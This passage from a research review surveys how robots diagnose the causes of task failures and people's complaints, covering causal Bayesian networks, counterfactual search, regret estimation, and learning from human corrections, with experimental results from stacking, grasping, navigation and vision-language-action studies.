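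Another objection is that Albert gives up 10 points and saves nothing, because the forest burns anyway. Herlau's principle is that agents are to blame for what they cause, even if the harm was unavoidable. The household example is a more practical defence of this principle. If both robots count only the difference they make, neither has a reason to stop, because the other would still keep the owner awake. If both avoid being a cause, the owner can sleep. But if only A learns this way and B never changes, the carpet gets dirtier and the owner sleeps no more than before.

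The experiment is a weak test of the Halpern–Pearl definition because it rarely produces cases like that of the two robots, where each had already made enough noise on its own. The episode ends when Albert's campfire burns the forest, usually before the pyromaniac has done anything. In the causal model, the forest would then have survived without the campfire, so even the simple test would have identified the campfire as the cause.

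Herlau tried the method on only one small problem and compared it only with ordinary Q-learning. He acknowledges that a designer could prevent the bad behaviour by adjusting the rewards in other ways, and a fixed penalty for camping unsafely would have been enough here. The designer supplied the causal model and decided a fire was worth −100 points. A household robot would have to work out from the owner's complaint how bad it was to be woken, and learn for itself which of its actions can wake people.

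## Finding the cause when a physical robot fails or displeases

Albert's causal model contained only a few events, and Herlau wrote it himself. A robot that handles objects needs a model of positions, heights and weights, and when something goes wrong it has to find which setting was at fault. Roboticists have built or proposed several systems to do this. Most start from a failure that the robot or an operator has detected, such as a cube lying on the table instead of the tower, and one starts from people's ratings. None starts from a spoken complaint, so they cover only the middle of the process, from knowing that something went wrong to knowing what would have worked.

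### Where the causal model comes from

People can write the model by hand, as Araujo and colleagues did for Kaspar. This takes little data, but the robot can find only the causes the author thought of.

A robot can also learn the model in a simulator by trying thousands of random settings. Choosing the settings at random rules out confounding, which is why medical researchers assign drugs at random. The robot can't break anything real in a simulator, but the simulated physics may differ from the kitchen's.

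The robot's own log comes from the real world, but it can mislead. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a design for a robot that learns from imagined alternatives, gives conditions for learning the effects of actions from a log. One is that the log includes everything that influenced the robot's choices. Suppose the robot used to stay in its dock whenever it heard snoring, but the log doesn't mention snoring. Early vacuuming will look safer than it is, because the robot mostly did it when nobody was asleep. Another condition is that the robot has tried the alternatives. If it always vacuumed at 6:30, its log contains no evidence about vacuuming at ten.

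Some researchers use a simulator directly as the causal model. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a method that takes a crash scene, removes some of the obstacles, reruns the simulation and checks whether the outcome changes. The method works even if nobody understands the controller. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) extends similar work to inputs that vary by degree, rather than only being present or absent. Its search is guided by the degree of responsibility, because a standard search soon takes too long.

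In *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control*, Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020) trained a neural network to alter the robot's camera image instead. In one task, a robot arm could reach a red object only by moving across other objects with small gaps between them. When a gap was too wide, the network looked for the smallest realistic change to the image that would let the controller succeed. Smith and Ramamoorthy note that somebody else then has to make that change in the real scene.

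All three methods find what should have been different about the robot's surroundings. But a reproach is about what the robot should have done, so a robot that receives one needs a model that includes its own actions as variables.

### The nearest state that would have succeeded

In *Why did I fail?* (2022), Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro taught robots to explain why a cube fell off another cube. Their model is a causal Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and, for each variable, a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. The variables were the upper cube's distance from the centre in two directions, the height of the drop, the colours of both cubes, and whether the upper cube stayed on. They simulated 20,000 drops with random settings. A standard algorithm found arrows to the outcome from the two distances and the height, but none from the colours.

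The model divides each distance into five intervals and the height into seven. After a failure, the robot runs a breadth-first search, checking every state one change away from the failed one, then every state two changes away, and so on. It stops at the first state with a predicted chance of success above 80 percent and explains the failure by the difference between the two states. A second model, learned from 800,000 simulated drops, covers dropping a ball into a plate, bowl or glass.

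| Failed attempt | Predicted chance of success | Change found by the search | Chance after the change | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube 2 cm off centre, dropped from 8 cm | 0% | Closer to the centre and a lower drop | 85% | Too high and too far to the front |
| Cube 1.5 cm off centre, dropped from 5 cm | 58% | A lower drop | 91% | Too high |
| Ball dropped near the edge of a large container | 73% | Less far to the right | 98% | Too far to the right |

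In the second example, moving the cube towards the centre would also have been enough. The robot mentions only the height because the search happened to try that first. A vacuuming robot could similarly explain that it started too early, even though using a quieter mode would also have been enough.

Even a learned model can need help from people. In the ball task, the algorithm found four links but could not determine which end of each was the cause, so Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro set their directions by hand.

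Although the method compares a failure with an imagined success, the review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* places it on Pearl's level of doing. The 91 percent in the table applies to a new cube dropped from the lower height. It doesn't account for the fact that this particular cube fell, perhaps because the gripper gave it a slight spin. Suppose every cube that stays on from the higher drop would also stay on from the lower one. Of 100 cubes dropped as in the second example, 42 fall, and 9 of those would also have fallen from the lower height. The probability that the fallen cube would have stayed on from the lower height is therefore 33/42, or 79 percent. A Bayesian network doesn't contain the assumptions about hidden factors that the robot needs to calculate this figure. *CAR-DESPOT* (2023), a paper on robot planning, uses a structural causal model, which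 also permits counterfactual inference.

### From simulation to reality

To test the simulated physics, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro had two real robots stack cubes 180 times each, five times at each of 36 combinations of position and height. They scored how closely the real success rates matched the predictions. The score was 71 percent for one robot, 69 percent for the other, and 72 percent for the ball task. These scores apply only to the predicted success rates. The researchers illustrated the explanations with examples but didn't measure how often they were correct.

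The biggest differences were in the higher drops, where real cubes began to fall off at around 2 or 3.5 cm, lower than the model predicted. This also affects the advice. In the second example in the table, the recommended height is between 3.2 and 4.5 cm, where real stacks had already become less reliable. Agreement between the two robots was 85 percent, higher than either robot's agreement with the simulation, so the simulator was probably a larger source of error than the differences between the robots.

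Later systems haven't removed this problem. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) criticizes earlier work for relying on unrealistic simulations or small collections of real failures, and for explaining failures only roughly, without showing how the robot should have moved. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) works from video, without a causal model of the task. Its system has to decide whether the task failed, find the moment and subtask where it went wrong, name the type of failure and its reason, and suggest a correction. This could help with failures that nobody thought to simulate, but the system can recognize a failure without necessarily calculating what would have prevented it.

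### Failures with an earlier cause

In *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) run the same search before the robot acts. If the predicted chance of success is too low, the robot changes its settings to those of the nearest state that should succeed. In simulation, 74 percent of randomly placed cubes fell without these corrections, and 1.9 percent fell with them.

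They then simulated towers of three cubes on a base, and trained one model on 40,000 placements of the first cube and another on 800,000 attempts at a whole tower. Without corrections, 81 percent of the towers failed. The single-cube model reduced this to 18 percent and the whole-tower model to 20 percent, so the extra data didn't lower the overall failure rate.

But only the whole-tower model can trace a collapse to an earlier action. In one test, a real robot placed each cube slightly off centre in the same direction. The single-cube model flagged none of these placements, but the tower fell at the third cube in all three trials. The whole-tower model identified the first cube as the one to move. With that cube closer to the centre, the tower stood in all three trials, even though the other two were as far off as before. A second example also went from three collapses to three successes.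 These 12 trials demonstrate the method but are too few to show how often it works on real robots.

The cause of a complaint may also be something the robot did much earlier. If an owner complains after slipping on a wet floor at breakfast, the cause may be that the robot didn't wring out the mop the night before. A model that covers only the robot's last action would miss this.

The whole-tower model also gives many false alarms. It predicted failure for 98 percent of the simulated towers, including 91 percent of those that would have stood. This hardly matters in a stacking task, where moving a cube takes very little effort, but a household robot that predicted displeasure as often would almost never vacuum.

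### Diagnosing and correcting a failed grasp

Another approach is to look for the nearest violation of a known condition instead of the nearest success. *Robot Action Diagnosis and Experience Correction by Falsifying Parameterised Execution Models* (Mitrevski, Plöger and Lakemeyer, 2021) applies this to a Toyota robot that grasps drawer handles. The model takes the gripper's position relative to the handle as input. It includes a predictor that estimates the chance of success at each position, and conditions for a successful grasp, such as the gripper not being above the handle. The researchers listed the possible conditions, and the robot learned from experience which ones a successful grasp satisfies.

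After a failed grasp, the program does the following:

1. It samples 200 positions around the failed one and notes which conditions they violate. If some of them are too far to the left, for example, "too far to the left" becomes a possible cause.
2. If it finds no violations, it widens the area and samples again.
3. It repeats the whole search 50 times and keeps the causes that appear in more than 80 percent of the runs.
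4. To correct the grasp, it generates 10 positions in the opposite direction from the violation. Of those that satisfy the conditions, it picks the one with the highest predicted chance of success.

The robot tried 100 grasps at random positions, and 84 failed. The researchers labelled 163 causes by hand. The most common were being too far from the handle (69) and too low (33). With suitable settings, the program found most of the causes, along with about 20 false ones, in about a second per failure. Searching a wider area produced more false causes.

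The program could correct only about a third of the failures. Mitrevski and colleagues trained a new predictor on these failures and their corrections, assuming that every correction would have worked. The robot then succeeded in 37 of 60 grasps with a version that favoured small corrections, and in 22 of 60 with one that favoured larger ones. The robot can therefore learn something from corrections it has never tried, though the experiment did not compare it with a robot that learned in another way.

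A weakness of this method is that it always reports a cause, because it keeps widening the search until it finds a violation. If the handle was greasy, the program would still report a wrong position as the cause. An earlier version of the model had no condition for being too far from the handle, so it couldn't have diagnosed the most common cause of failure. The researchers kept adding conditions until the program could diagnose most failures of interest. An owner's complaint could help by naming a cause the model lacks, such as a greasy handle.

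Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz (2026), in *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery*, avoid this fault. They learned their model from logs of 1,742 successful runs in which a simulated robot carried milk from a kitchen counter to a table. The model covers five settings: the robot's two coordinates at the counter, its two at the table, and the arm it used. After a failed plan, the program finds the setting whose value has the least support in the model and recommends a better range for it. The robot tries this recommendation once and drops it if the next attempt also fails. If all the settings lie outside the range of the successful runs, the program reports that instead of recommending a correction.

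Planning with a diagnosis led to 10.3 percent fewer failed attempts than drawing new plans from the same model without one, and 37 percent fewer when the model was deliberately degraded. But logs of successes show only what successful runs had in common, so the program identifies what was unusual about the failed plan, which may not have caused the failure.

### Inferring what the robot couldn't see

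*WhatIf* lets a robot use a failed attempt as evidence about hidden factors, which is the abduction step. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a robot arm pushes a red block, which hits a blue one. A neural network estimates hidden properties such as mass and friction, along with any random disturbance, from how far the blocks move. It then predicts what other actions would have done under the same conditions. For each action, it builds a new graph of which objects affect one another. If the robot grasped the red block instead of pushing it, for example, the link between the two blocks might disappear.

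The robot can then calculate its regret:

regret = average of (score of the best alternative − score of what the robot did)

The average is over all the physical conditions that fit what happened. The best alternative is the single course of action with the highest average score. Suppose the robot tried and failed to separate the two blocks, where success scores 1 and failure scores 0. If the best alternative was a harder push that would have worked in 70 percent of those conditions, the regret is 0.7. If the blocks were glued together and no available action could have separated them, the regret is 0, and the robot has no reason to change how it pushes.

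Yang and colleagues use regret to separate failures caused by the choice of action from failures that no action could have avoided. But a positive regret doesn't show that the robot should have known better. If a block looks like wood but is made of lead, the regret is the same whether or not the robot could have found out. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame accounts for this because it uses what the robot believed beforehand. A regret of zero can also be wrong if the robot failed to consider the action that would have worked.

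The comparison leads to three updates:

1. For the next attempt, the robot keeps its estimates of lasting properties such as mass and friction, but not of passing disturbances. It starts from the plan that would have worked best last time.
2. The robot trains the policy that suggests its plans, giving more weight to actions that would have done better than the one it took. It can therefore learn from actions it never carried out.
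3. If an imagined action would have caused a collision, the robot adds it to a safety check for later decisions.

The robot also changes its plan only if the new one is unlikely to do worse than the old one under the same imagined conditions. This comparison also saves computation. If the plans' scores have a correlation of 0.9, the robot needs only a tenth as many simulations to rank them as reliably as it would by testing each plan under separate conditions.

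Yang and colleagues use two models that fit all the same data to prove that their design can't learn individual counterfactuals from data alone either. To choose between such models, *WhatIf* relies on assumptions about how actions work, supported by a check during training. The network predicts the result of another action, infers the physical conditions from that prediction, and tests whether those conditions reproduce what really happened. But both models in the proof would pass this check, so it can't show which is right. A simulator can help because researchers can copy a situation exactly and try another action, but then the robot again depends on the simulator's accuracy.

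Yang and colleagues describe how they would test the design but report no results. They propose to measure how often the recommended alternative would have turned a failure into a success, and whether the estimated regret matches the regret in the simulator.

Sometimes the hidden fault is in the robot's perception. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) tries to distinguish faults that set off the same warning. It treats each possible fault as a separate intervention and uses the robot's existing estimate of its own state for the abduction step. A vacuuming robot might need this to find out whether it ignored a sleeping owner or never detected one.

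### Causes inside a neural network

Some newer robots use a robot foundation model, a large neural network that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. Such a network may have no variable called "drop height" to search. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) proposes applying Halpern's 2015 definition of actual cause to the network's internal parts, and illustrates this with a simple simulation.

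A robot drives at 1 metre per second towards a person 2 metres away. One part of its controller detects the person and should make it brake, but a second part, the suppressor, blocks the braking. A third part, the drive, speeds the robot up whenever it is too slow. The robot comes within 0.3 metres of the person after 1.7 seconds, which counts as a failure.

Suppose an engineer replays this with the suppressor switched off. The robot brakes, but the drive pushes it forward again, and it still gets too close after 3.3 seconds. A simple test of what made a difference would therefore not count the suppressor as a cause. During the real incident, however, the drive was idle because the robot never slowed down. If the engineer keeps the drive idle and switches off the suppressor, the robot stops in time. The suppressor is thus an actual cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and the engineer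 has to fix both parts to prevent another failure.

Ko acknowledges that this test uses a hypothetical robot that slows while its drive stays idle, a combination the real controller would never produce. A real network may also have millions of parts to search, and the method requires a simulator that reproduces the incident accurately. Ko hasn't yet tested it on a real robot foundation model.

### When the failure is a bad impression

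A robot can also finish its task and still displease people. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation Robots*, Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) built a causal model of how people rate a robot that guides them. They used existing data from 60 people who followed a robot through a warehouse in virtual reality. The data contain 2,964 samples, each with eight seconds of movement and ratings from 1 to 5 of how competent the robot was and how clear its intentions were. The researchers counted ratings of 4 and 5 as high and the rest as low.

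The researchers drew the causal graph by hand because there was too little data to learn it reliably. In this graph, the ratings depend on which way the robot initially faces, how much it turns, whether it turns towards the goal, and whether it moves closer to it. The follower's own movement is partly an effect of the ratings, so the search doesn't try to change it. A model based only on correlations might show that people rate the robot higher when they stand close to it, and wrongly recommend moving them closer.

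The model learns its probabilities from data in which similar movements are grouped. In tests on people whose data it hadn't seen, it predicted high or low competence correctly 83.5 percent of the time, compared with 81.4 percent for the best earlier method. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.78, compared with 0.73. When the model predicts a low rating, a breadth-first search looks for the nearest movement with at least a 90 percent chance of a high one. The search covers only combinations that appear more than five times in the data.

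Eighty people watched overhead videos of the robot's original and altered movements and rated how competent they thought the follower found the robot. Half saw ten scenes that the model had correctly predicted would get a low rating, and their average rating rose from 1.96 for the original movements to 3.59 for the altered ones. The other half saw ten scenes for which the model had mistakenly predicted a low rating, and their average rose from 2.69 to 3.42.

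The second result may depend on who rated the robot. In those scenes, the person who had followed the robot gave it a 4 or 5, but the people who watched the videos gave the same movements only 2.69. Diehl and colleagues suggest that the model had found further movements that an average user would want corrected. People watching from above may also judge a robot differently from the person behind it. If so, the study shows that the changes please spectators, but a follower might already have been happy with the original movements.

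Diehl and colleagues point out other limits. They couldn't know how the follower and other pedestrians would have reacted to the robot's altered movements, so they kept these people's original movements. As a result, the robot pulls away from the follower in some videos, which viewers may have taken for poor coordination. The model leaves out walls and pedestrians, and in one of the 20 scenes the altered movements sent the robot toward a wall. Leaving these out also breaks the assumption that no hidden factor influences both the robot's movement and the ratings. The researchers suggest passing the recommended movements to a planner that avoids obstacles, then repeating the study in virtual reality with people who follow the robot themselves.

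A rating is more like a complaint than a fallen cube is, because it records what somebody thought of the robot. But the researchers asked for these ratings at random moments, whereas an owner decides when to complain. The model also has no variable for who gives the rating, so it predicts what people in general would think and can't learn that a particular owner minds being woken.

### Starting from a spoken complaint

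A complaint could replace the detected failure in these systems. In the stacking and grasping studies, the researchers decided in advance what counted as a failure, but an owner who says "you shouldn't have woken me" may be describing one that the robot's model doesn't include. The robot would first have to turn the remark into something it can check, such as whether the owner was asleep before 6:30 and awake afterwards, and decide how much of its log to search. A language model could probably help, but these studies don't test that.

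The robot also needs a model of the person. A simulator can drop 20,000 cubes, but it can't measure how lightly this owner sleeps. Collecting the ratings from 60 people took months. A household robot could start with a general model from many homes and adjust it after each complaint. The distinction in *WhatIf* between lasting properties, such as being a light sleeper, and passing disturbances would be useful here.

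An owner may be unhappy without complaining, so the model's outcome should be whether the owner woke up and minded. The model should treat a complaint as evidence of both.

The nearest alternative isn't always the best, because a breadth-first search counts the changes without weighing their drawbacks. If several changes would have let the owner sleep, the robot could ask which one they prefer.

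## Learning from people who say what should have been different

People often name the better alternative without being asked. An owner might tell a robot "you should have stayed in your dock" or "that would have been fine at noon". The speaker has done part of the counterfactual inference, and the robot has to decide what to learn from the remark.

### Adding an alternative to a bad mark

TAMER (Knox and Stone, 2008) trains an agent through a human trainer's approval and disapproval. After an action, the trainer can give a mark of +1 or −1. The agent learns a function H(s, a) that predicts the mark for action a in situation s, and always chooses the action with the highest predicted mark. The agent doesn't plan ahead, because the method assumes the trainer has already considered the long-term consequences.

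If the robot gets −1 for vacuuming at 6:30, it learns that this was bad but not what would have been good. Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, let the trainer add one of two kinds of counterfactual to a negative mark:

- A counterfactual action changes what the agent did and keeps the situation the same. From "you should have stayed in your dock", the robot gets the extra example (6:30 on a day off, stay docked, +1).
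- A counterfactual state changes the situation and keeps the action the same. From "that would have been fine at noon", it gets (noon, vacuum, +1).

The agent then adjusts H to reduce this total:

loss = (H(s, a) − f)² + (H(s′, a′) − f′)² + max(0, cos(E(s, a), E(s′, a′)))

- s, a and f are the actual situation, action and mark.
- s′, a′ and f′ are the counterfactual ones.
- E is the neural network's internal representation of a case, and cos measures how similar two representations are.

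The squared terms treat the good case and the bad case as ordinary training examples. The cosine term penalizes the network for representing the two similarly.

Here the trainer supplies the counterfactual, so the robot doesn't have to calculate it. The robot learns from it as if it had really happened. This should help most early in training, when the robot rarely does anything right and so sees few examples of good behaviour.

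Karalus and Lindner tested this in three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and finding a goal in a grid. No people took part. For each task, they first trained another agent to solve it, then used that agent's policy to produce the marks and counterfactuals. They trained each learner 25 times from different random starting points.

Learners with counterfactuals improved faster than plain TAMER, mainly early in training, but plain TAMER later caught up. The paper shows the gain in graphs and doesn't give a single number for it. Counterfactual actions helped more than counterfactual states, which did poorly in some tasks. Karalus and Lindner attribute this to the agent already knowing how to reach the situation it was in, so it can use the better action next time.

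The benefit of counterfactuals went beyond having more data. Learning was slower when the simulated trainer instead added a correct example unrelated to the mistake. But the researchers also switched off the cosine term in that test, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the choice of example. Counterfactuals about what would have been worse also helped, though less than those about what would have been better.

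A real owner would find it harder to give counterfactual states. The method needs a complete description of the situation, but an owner who says "at noon" changes only one variable, so the robot has to guess whether anyone is napping. Karalus and Lindner suggest extracting counterfactuals from speech or letting people drag objects around on a screen. They leave open how people would use such tools and how much effort it would take.

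### Finding the feature that misled the robot

Sometimes a person can see that the robot failed but can't tell what should have been different. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, have the system propose the counterfactual and the person judge it. In their example, a factory trained a robot on ceramic and metal mugs, and it crashes into the coffee table when its new owner asks for a glass one. The owner might reasonably suspect the table. The method works as follows:

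1. The owner watches the failure and demonstrates what the robot should have done.
2. The system edits the scene, for example by changing an object's colour or removing it, and runs the robot's policy on each edited version. It looks for the fewest edits that would have made the policy act like the owner at every step, within a small tolerance.
3. The system shows the owner the result, such as the robot successfully fetching a ceramic mug, and asks whether the material should matter.
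4. If the owner says no, the system copies the demonstration with every material it knows and trains the policy on all the copies. If the owner says yes, it trains on the original demonstration alone.

Unlike the search in the stacking studies, this one looks for a scene in which the robot would have behaved differently. The system can test each scene by running the robot's policy on it, so it doesn't need a model of how glass breaks. Suppose a vacuuming robot has learned to stay docked when it sees someone asleep in a bed, but wakes its owner, who is asleep on the sofa. The search would find that the robot would have stayed docked if the sofa had been a bed. Once the owner says that the furniture doesn't matter, the robot can also learn to avoid waking people in armchairs.

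Peng and colleagues tested the method in three simulated domains:

- 2D Navigation: an agent has 20 steps to reach a coloured goal, sometimes with a distracting object nearby.
- Minigrid: an agent has 35 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.
- VIMA: a robot arm picks up an object and puts it on another one. There are 29 possible shapes and 81 possible colours.

In a pilot study, five people tried to identify the relevant features in VIMA without counterfactuals, and none did better than chance. The main study collected 240 responses from 20 participants across 12 tasks. People identified the feature behind a failure significantly more accurately when they saw a counterfactual demonstration than when they saw only the failure. This was true in all three domains, and the improvement was largest in VIMA, which has the most features to choose from.

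The participants also had to judge whether the feature mattered for a goal the researchers gave them. For example, if the goal was "go to the blue object", a counterfactual with a red object shouldn't count as a success. The participants recognized this 79 percent of the time.

A program provided the demonstrations instead of the participants, so the study leaves out the most laborious part of the method. Its design is also unclear. The paper says it compared separate groups, but describes people seeing the counterfactual after they had already answered without it. If the same people answered twice, their second look at the failure may explain some of the improvement.

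Peng and colleagues tested the effect on learning by retraining policies with simulated answers that were as accurate as the participants'. More accurate answers led to better policies for the same number of demonstrations. However, the search tries every value of every feature and requires software that can edit the scene realistically, which is difficult in a cluttered home. The owner also can't give a mixed answer, such as "blue and green mugs are fine, but red ones aren't." According to MIT's *A faster way to teach a robot*, the team hoped to try the method on real robots next.

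### What "no" refers to

Both methods receive the person's feedback in a form the learner can use directly. With speech, the robot must first work out what the person is objecting to. *Interactive task learning via embodied corrective feedback* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2020) studied this with a simulated agent that stacks ten coloured blocks. The towers must obey rules, but the agent doesn't know the rules or the words for colours. When it breaks a rule, a simulated teacher says something like "No, red blocks should be on blue blocks."

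This sentence could mean that every red block must sit on a blue one, or that every blue block must have a red one on top. The agent assumes that the teacher is telling the truth and talking about its latest action. The teacher must then have meant a rule that really applies and that this action broke. If the teacher points at the tower, there are two possibilities:

- The agent put a red block on a block that isn't blue, which breaks the rule about red blocks.
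- The agent put a block that isn't red on a blue block, which breaks the rule about blue blocks.

Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that the top block is red and 80 percent sure that the lower one isn't blue, and considers both rules equally likely. The probability that it is right about both colours is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the probability that it is wrong about both is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. After the correction, the agent can be 97 percent sure (0.72/0.74) that the teacher meant the rule about red blocks and that it judged both colours correctly. The same remark therefore teaches it a rule and improves its understanding of two words.

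The teacher may instead point at a block on the table. This means that the latest action used up a block needed for another one, so the agent can't finish without undoing that action. If the agent is less than 70 percent confident about which rule the teacher meant, it asks a yes-or-no question that will identify the rule, such as "Is the top block red?"

Appelgren and Lascarides compared this agent with two others. One ignored the words after "no" but could still see where the teacher pointed, and the other learned nothing from one problem to the next. The table gives the average number of mistakes over 50 building problems with the same hidden rules.

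| Hidden rules | Learns nothing | Learns from "no" and pointing | Uses the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One about which colours go together, one limiting the number of a colour | 200 | 75 | 15 |
| Two about which colours go together | 242 | 100 | 26 |
| Three about which colours go together | 288 | 126 | 38 |

In a separate test with three rules, the agent made 27 mistakes instead of 38 when it also treated silence as approval and understood remarks such as "that is wrong for the same reason".

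People often leave out the reason for a correction. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023) is motivated by the example of a robot that wipes tables. It should wipe off marker quickly and firmly, but wipe up almonds slowly and gently so they don't fly everywhere. A teacher who sees it scattering almonds may say only "no, gently", and the robot has to work out when to be gentle.

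The agent considers every rule that fits the situation and counts the evidence for and against each one. If an owner says "no, quietly" on a Sunday morning, the robot should perhaps be quiet on Sundays, in the mornings, or only on Sunday mornings. Suppose each rule starts with one point for it and one against. The remark adds a point for each rule, which raises its probability to 2/3. If the owner then approves of loud vacuuming on a Sunday afternoon, the Sunday rule falls to 2/4. If the owner says "no, quietly" again on a Tuesday morning, the morning rule rises to 3/4 and becomes the most probable. When the agent isn't sure what situation it is in, it adds a fraction of a point instead.

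The agent also has to learn what "gently" means. A correction gives it an example of a movement that wasn't gentle. If it later hears "yes" in a situation where it is confident that gentleness was required, it has an example of a gentle movement.

The experiments replaced wiping with an abstract task in which the agent saw a coloured shape and chose a speed, an energy and a direction. These are the average numbers of mistakes in 100 situations, over five trials:

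| Teacher's corrections | Random choices | Learns only from "yes" and "no" | Uses the whole correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the full rule | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| Leave out the reason for half the rules | 31 | 16 | 11 |

Using the words reduced mistakes in both cases. The two rows don't show how much harder partial corrections are to learn from, because the rules differed and even random choices led to twice as many mistakes in the second row. The teacher also had to mention every relevant colour in at least one full correction, because the agent had no other way to discover it.

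Later work applies this reasoning to physical objects. If a user asks for a granny smith and then corrects the robot for picking up the wrong apple, the robot can infer that this apple isn't a granny smith. *SECURE* (2024) combines such inferences with modern perception and aims to test them in the real world.

### Talking to vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models are robot foundation models that accept ordinary language, so the simplest approach is to add the correction to the instruction. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, found that this doesn't work well. They collected failed attempts by five models at simulated pick-and-place tasks and had another AI model watch each failure and write a correction. When they checked 50 of these corrections by hand, 44 matched what had gone wrong.

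They then repeated each failed attempt from the same starting position in three ways: with the correction, with the correction reversed (for example, "left" instead of "right"), and with no correction but a new random seed.

| Models | Failed attempts | Succeeded on a plain retry | With the correction | With the reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general models | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
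| Two models designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The plain retry had an advantage because both kinds of correction reused the random seed of the failed attempt. Comparing the two corrections with each other is more informative, and none of the five models did significantly better with the right correction than with the reversed one.

Park and colleagues suspected that the training data let models ignore the instruction when choosing each movement. A typical recording has one instruction for the whole episode, such as "put the carrot on the plate", so a model can use the words only to identify the task. They retrained the models with a separate instruction for each segment of a recording. The models then moved in the direction stated in the correction about 84 percent of the time. Models retrained on the original instructions did so about 53 percent of the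 time, where chance is 50 percent.

Yet the retrained models recovered from only 12.1 percent of their failures when given a correction, compared with 14.4 percent when they retried without one. The models also failed a stricter test, in which the instruction specified which way to approach a carrot to avoid a barrier they couldn't see. Every time a model completed the task, its gripper had passed over the barrier. All the tests were in simulation, with one type of robot and short tasks.

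*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) applies a person's correction directly to the robot's movements. The person watches a failure and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds." A language model converts this into a direction, an amount and a time window, and a program adds a small movement in that direction to the robot's commands during that window. The vision-language-action model does the rest of the task as usual.

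A push can fix only some failures, because it can correct an error of distance or force but not the choice of the wrong bowl. Kwon and colleagues sorted the failures of two models on unfamiliar instructions. In about half, the models misunderstood the task, and in about a quarter they picked the wrong object. In another 22 to 23 percent, they reached for the right object but moved too far, too little or with the wrong force. In the rest, they stopped after the first step.

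On a real robot arm, the corrections worked well for this kind of error. After the researchers moved the arm's base, it picked up and placed a familiar object in 10 of 30 attempts without corrections and in all 30 with them, in each of two conditions. With a new object, corrections raised successes from 2 to 24 out of 30. The arm failed every attempt to fold a shirt or stack boxes, with or without a correction, because it never got past the first step.

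In simulation, the corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. These figures include some luck, because Park and colleagues' results show that a retry alone can rescue many failures, and Kwon and colleagues didn't test plain retries for comparison. The researchers wrote the corrections themselves, so it isn't known how well an ordinary owner would judge the size and timing of the push. The robot learns nothing from a correction and needs a new one for each new task.

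Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, do turn corrections into something the robot can reuse. The person takes control when the robot is about to fail, finishes the difficult part and says what the problem was, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". The system then does the following:

1. A vision-language model finds the objects that matter and tracks their positions before and during the takeover.
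2. It proposes a penalty and a condition for applying it. Here, the robot would be penalized for tilting the mug, but only while placing it.
3. The system sets the threshold for stepping in from the robot's behaviour just before the person took over.
4. It checks that the penalty is higher before the takeover than during the person's correction. If it isn't, the vision-language model revises the proposal.

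When the condition applies later, the robot considers several movements, predicts how each would move the objects, and chooses the one with the lowest penalty. Bahety and colleagues call their search for a simple explanation of the takeover "abduction", using the word more loosely than Pearl does.

A real robot given 3 to 6 corrections per task completed 61.0 percent of its task stages, compared with 35.1 percent for the next-best method. In a simulated task with a coffee mug, success reached 84 percent after 8 corrections. Retraining the model directly on people's corrective movements reached 28 percent, with either the same number of corrections or three times as many (the paper gives both figures). In another test, the researchers deliberately steered the robot towards a coffee machine's steam handle in 10 new scenes. After a single correction about the handle, the robot avoided hitting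 it in all 10.

These results suggest that a spoken correction is much more useful if a separate program works out what it means for the robot's movements. None of the three studies tested complaints that don't say what the robot should have done instead.

### When the person is wrong

People can be wrong about what should have been different. The methods differ in what people must provide and in how much these mistakes affect the results.

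| Method | What the person has to do | What a mistake can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Karalus and Lindner | Mark an action as bad and name a better action or situation | A false training example |
| Peng and colleagues | Demonstrate the task once and say whether a feature matters | Many false demonstrations |
| Appelgren and Lascarides | State the broken rule straight after the mistake, and sometimes point or answer a question | A wrong rule and wrong meanings for words |
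| Kwon and colleagues | Judge the direction, size and timing of an error from a video | A push that spoils a good attempt |
| Bahety and colleagues | Take over the robot and describe the problem | A penalty for the wrong thing, unless the check catches it |

Karalus and Lindner made some of the simulated trainer's feedback random. Learners given counterfactual actions still did better than plain TAMER, but those given counterfactual states struggled to match it. There are far more possible states than actions, so a randomly chosen state is less likely to be useful.

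The damage could be greater with Peng and colleagues' method, because the system uses the person's answer to generate many new demonstrations. If an owner says that colour doesn't matter when it does, the system could turn one correct demonstration into about 80 misleading ones in VIMA. Participants failed to recognize that a feature mattered 21 percent of the time. The retraining experiments covered only features that were irrelevant, so they didn't measure how much harm this mistake does.

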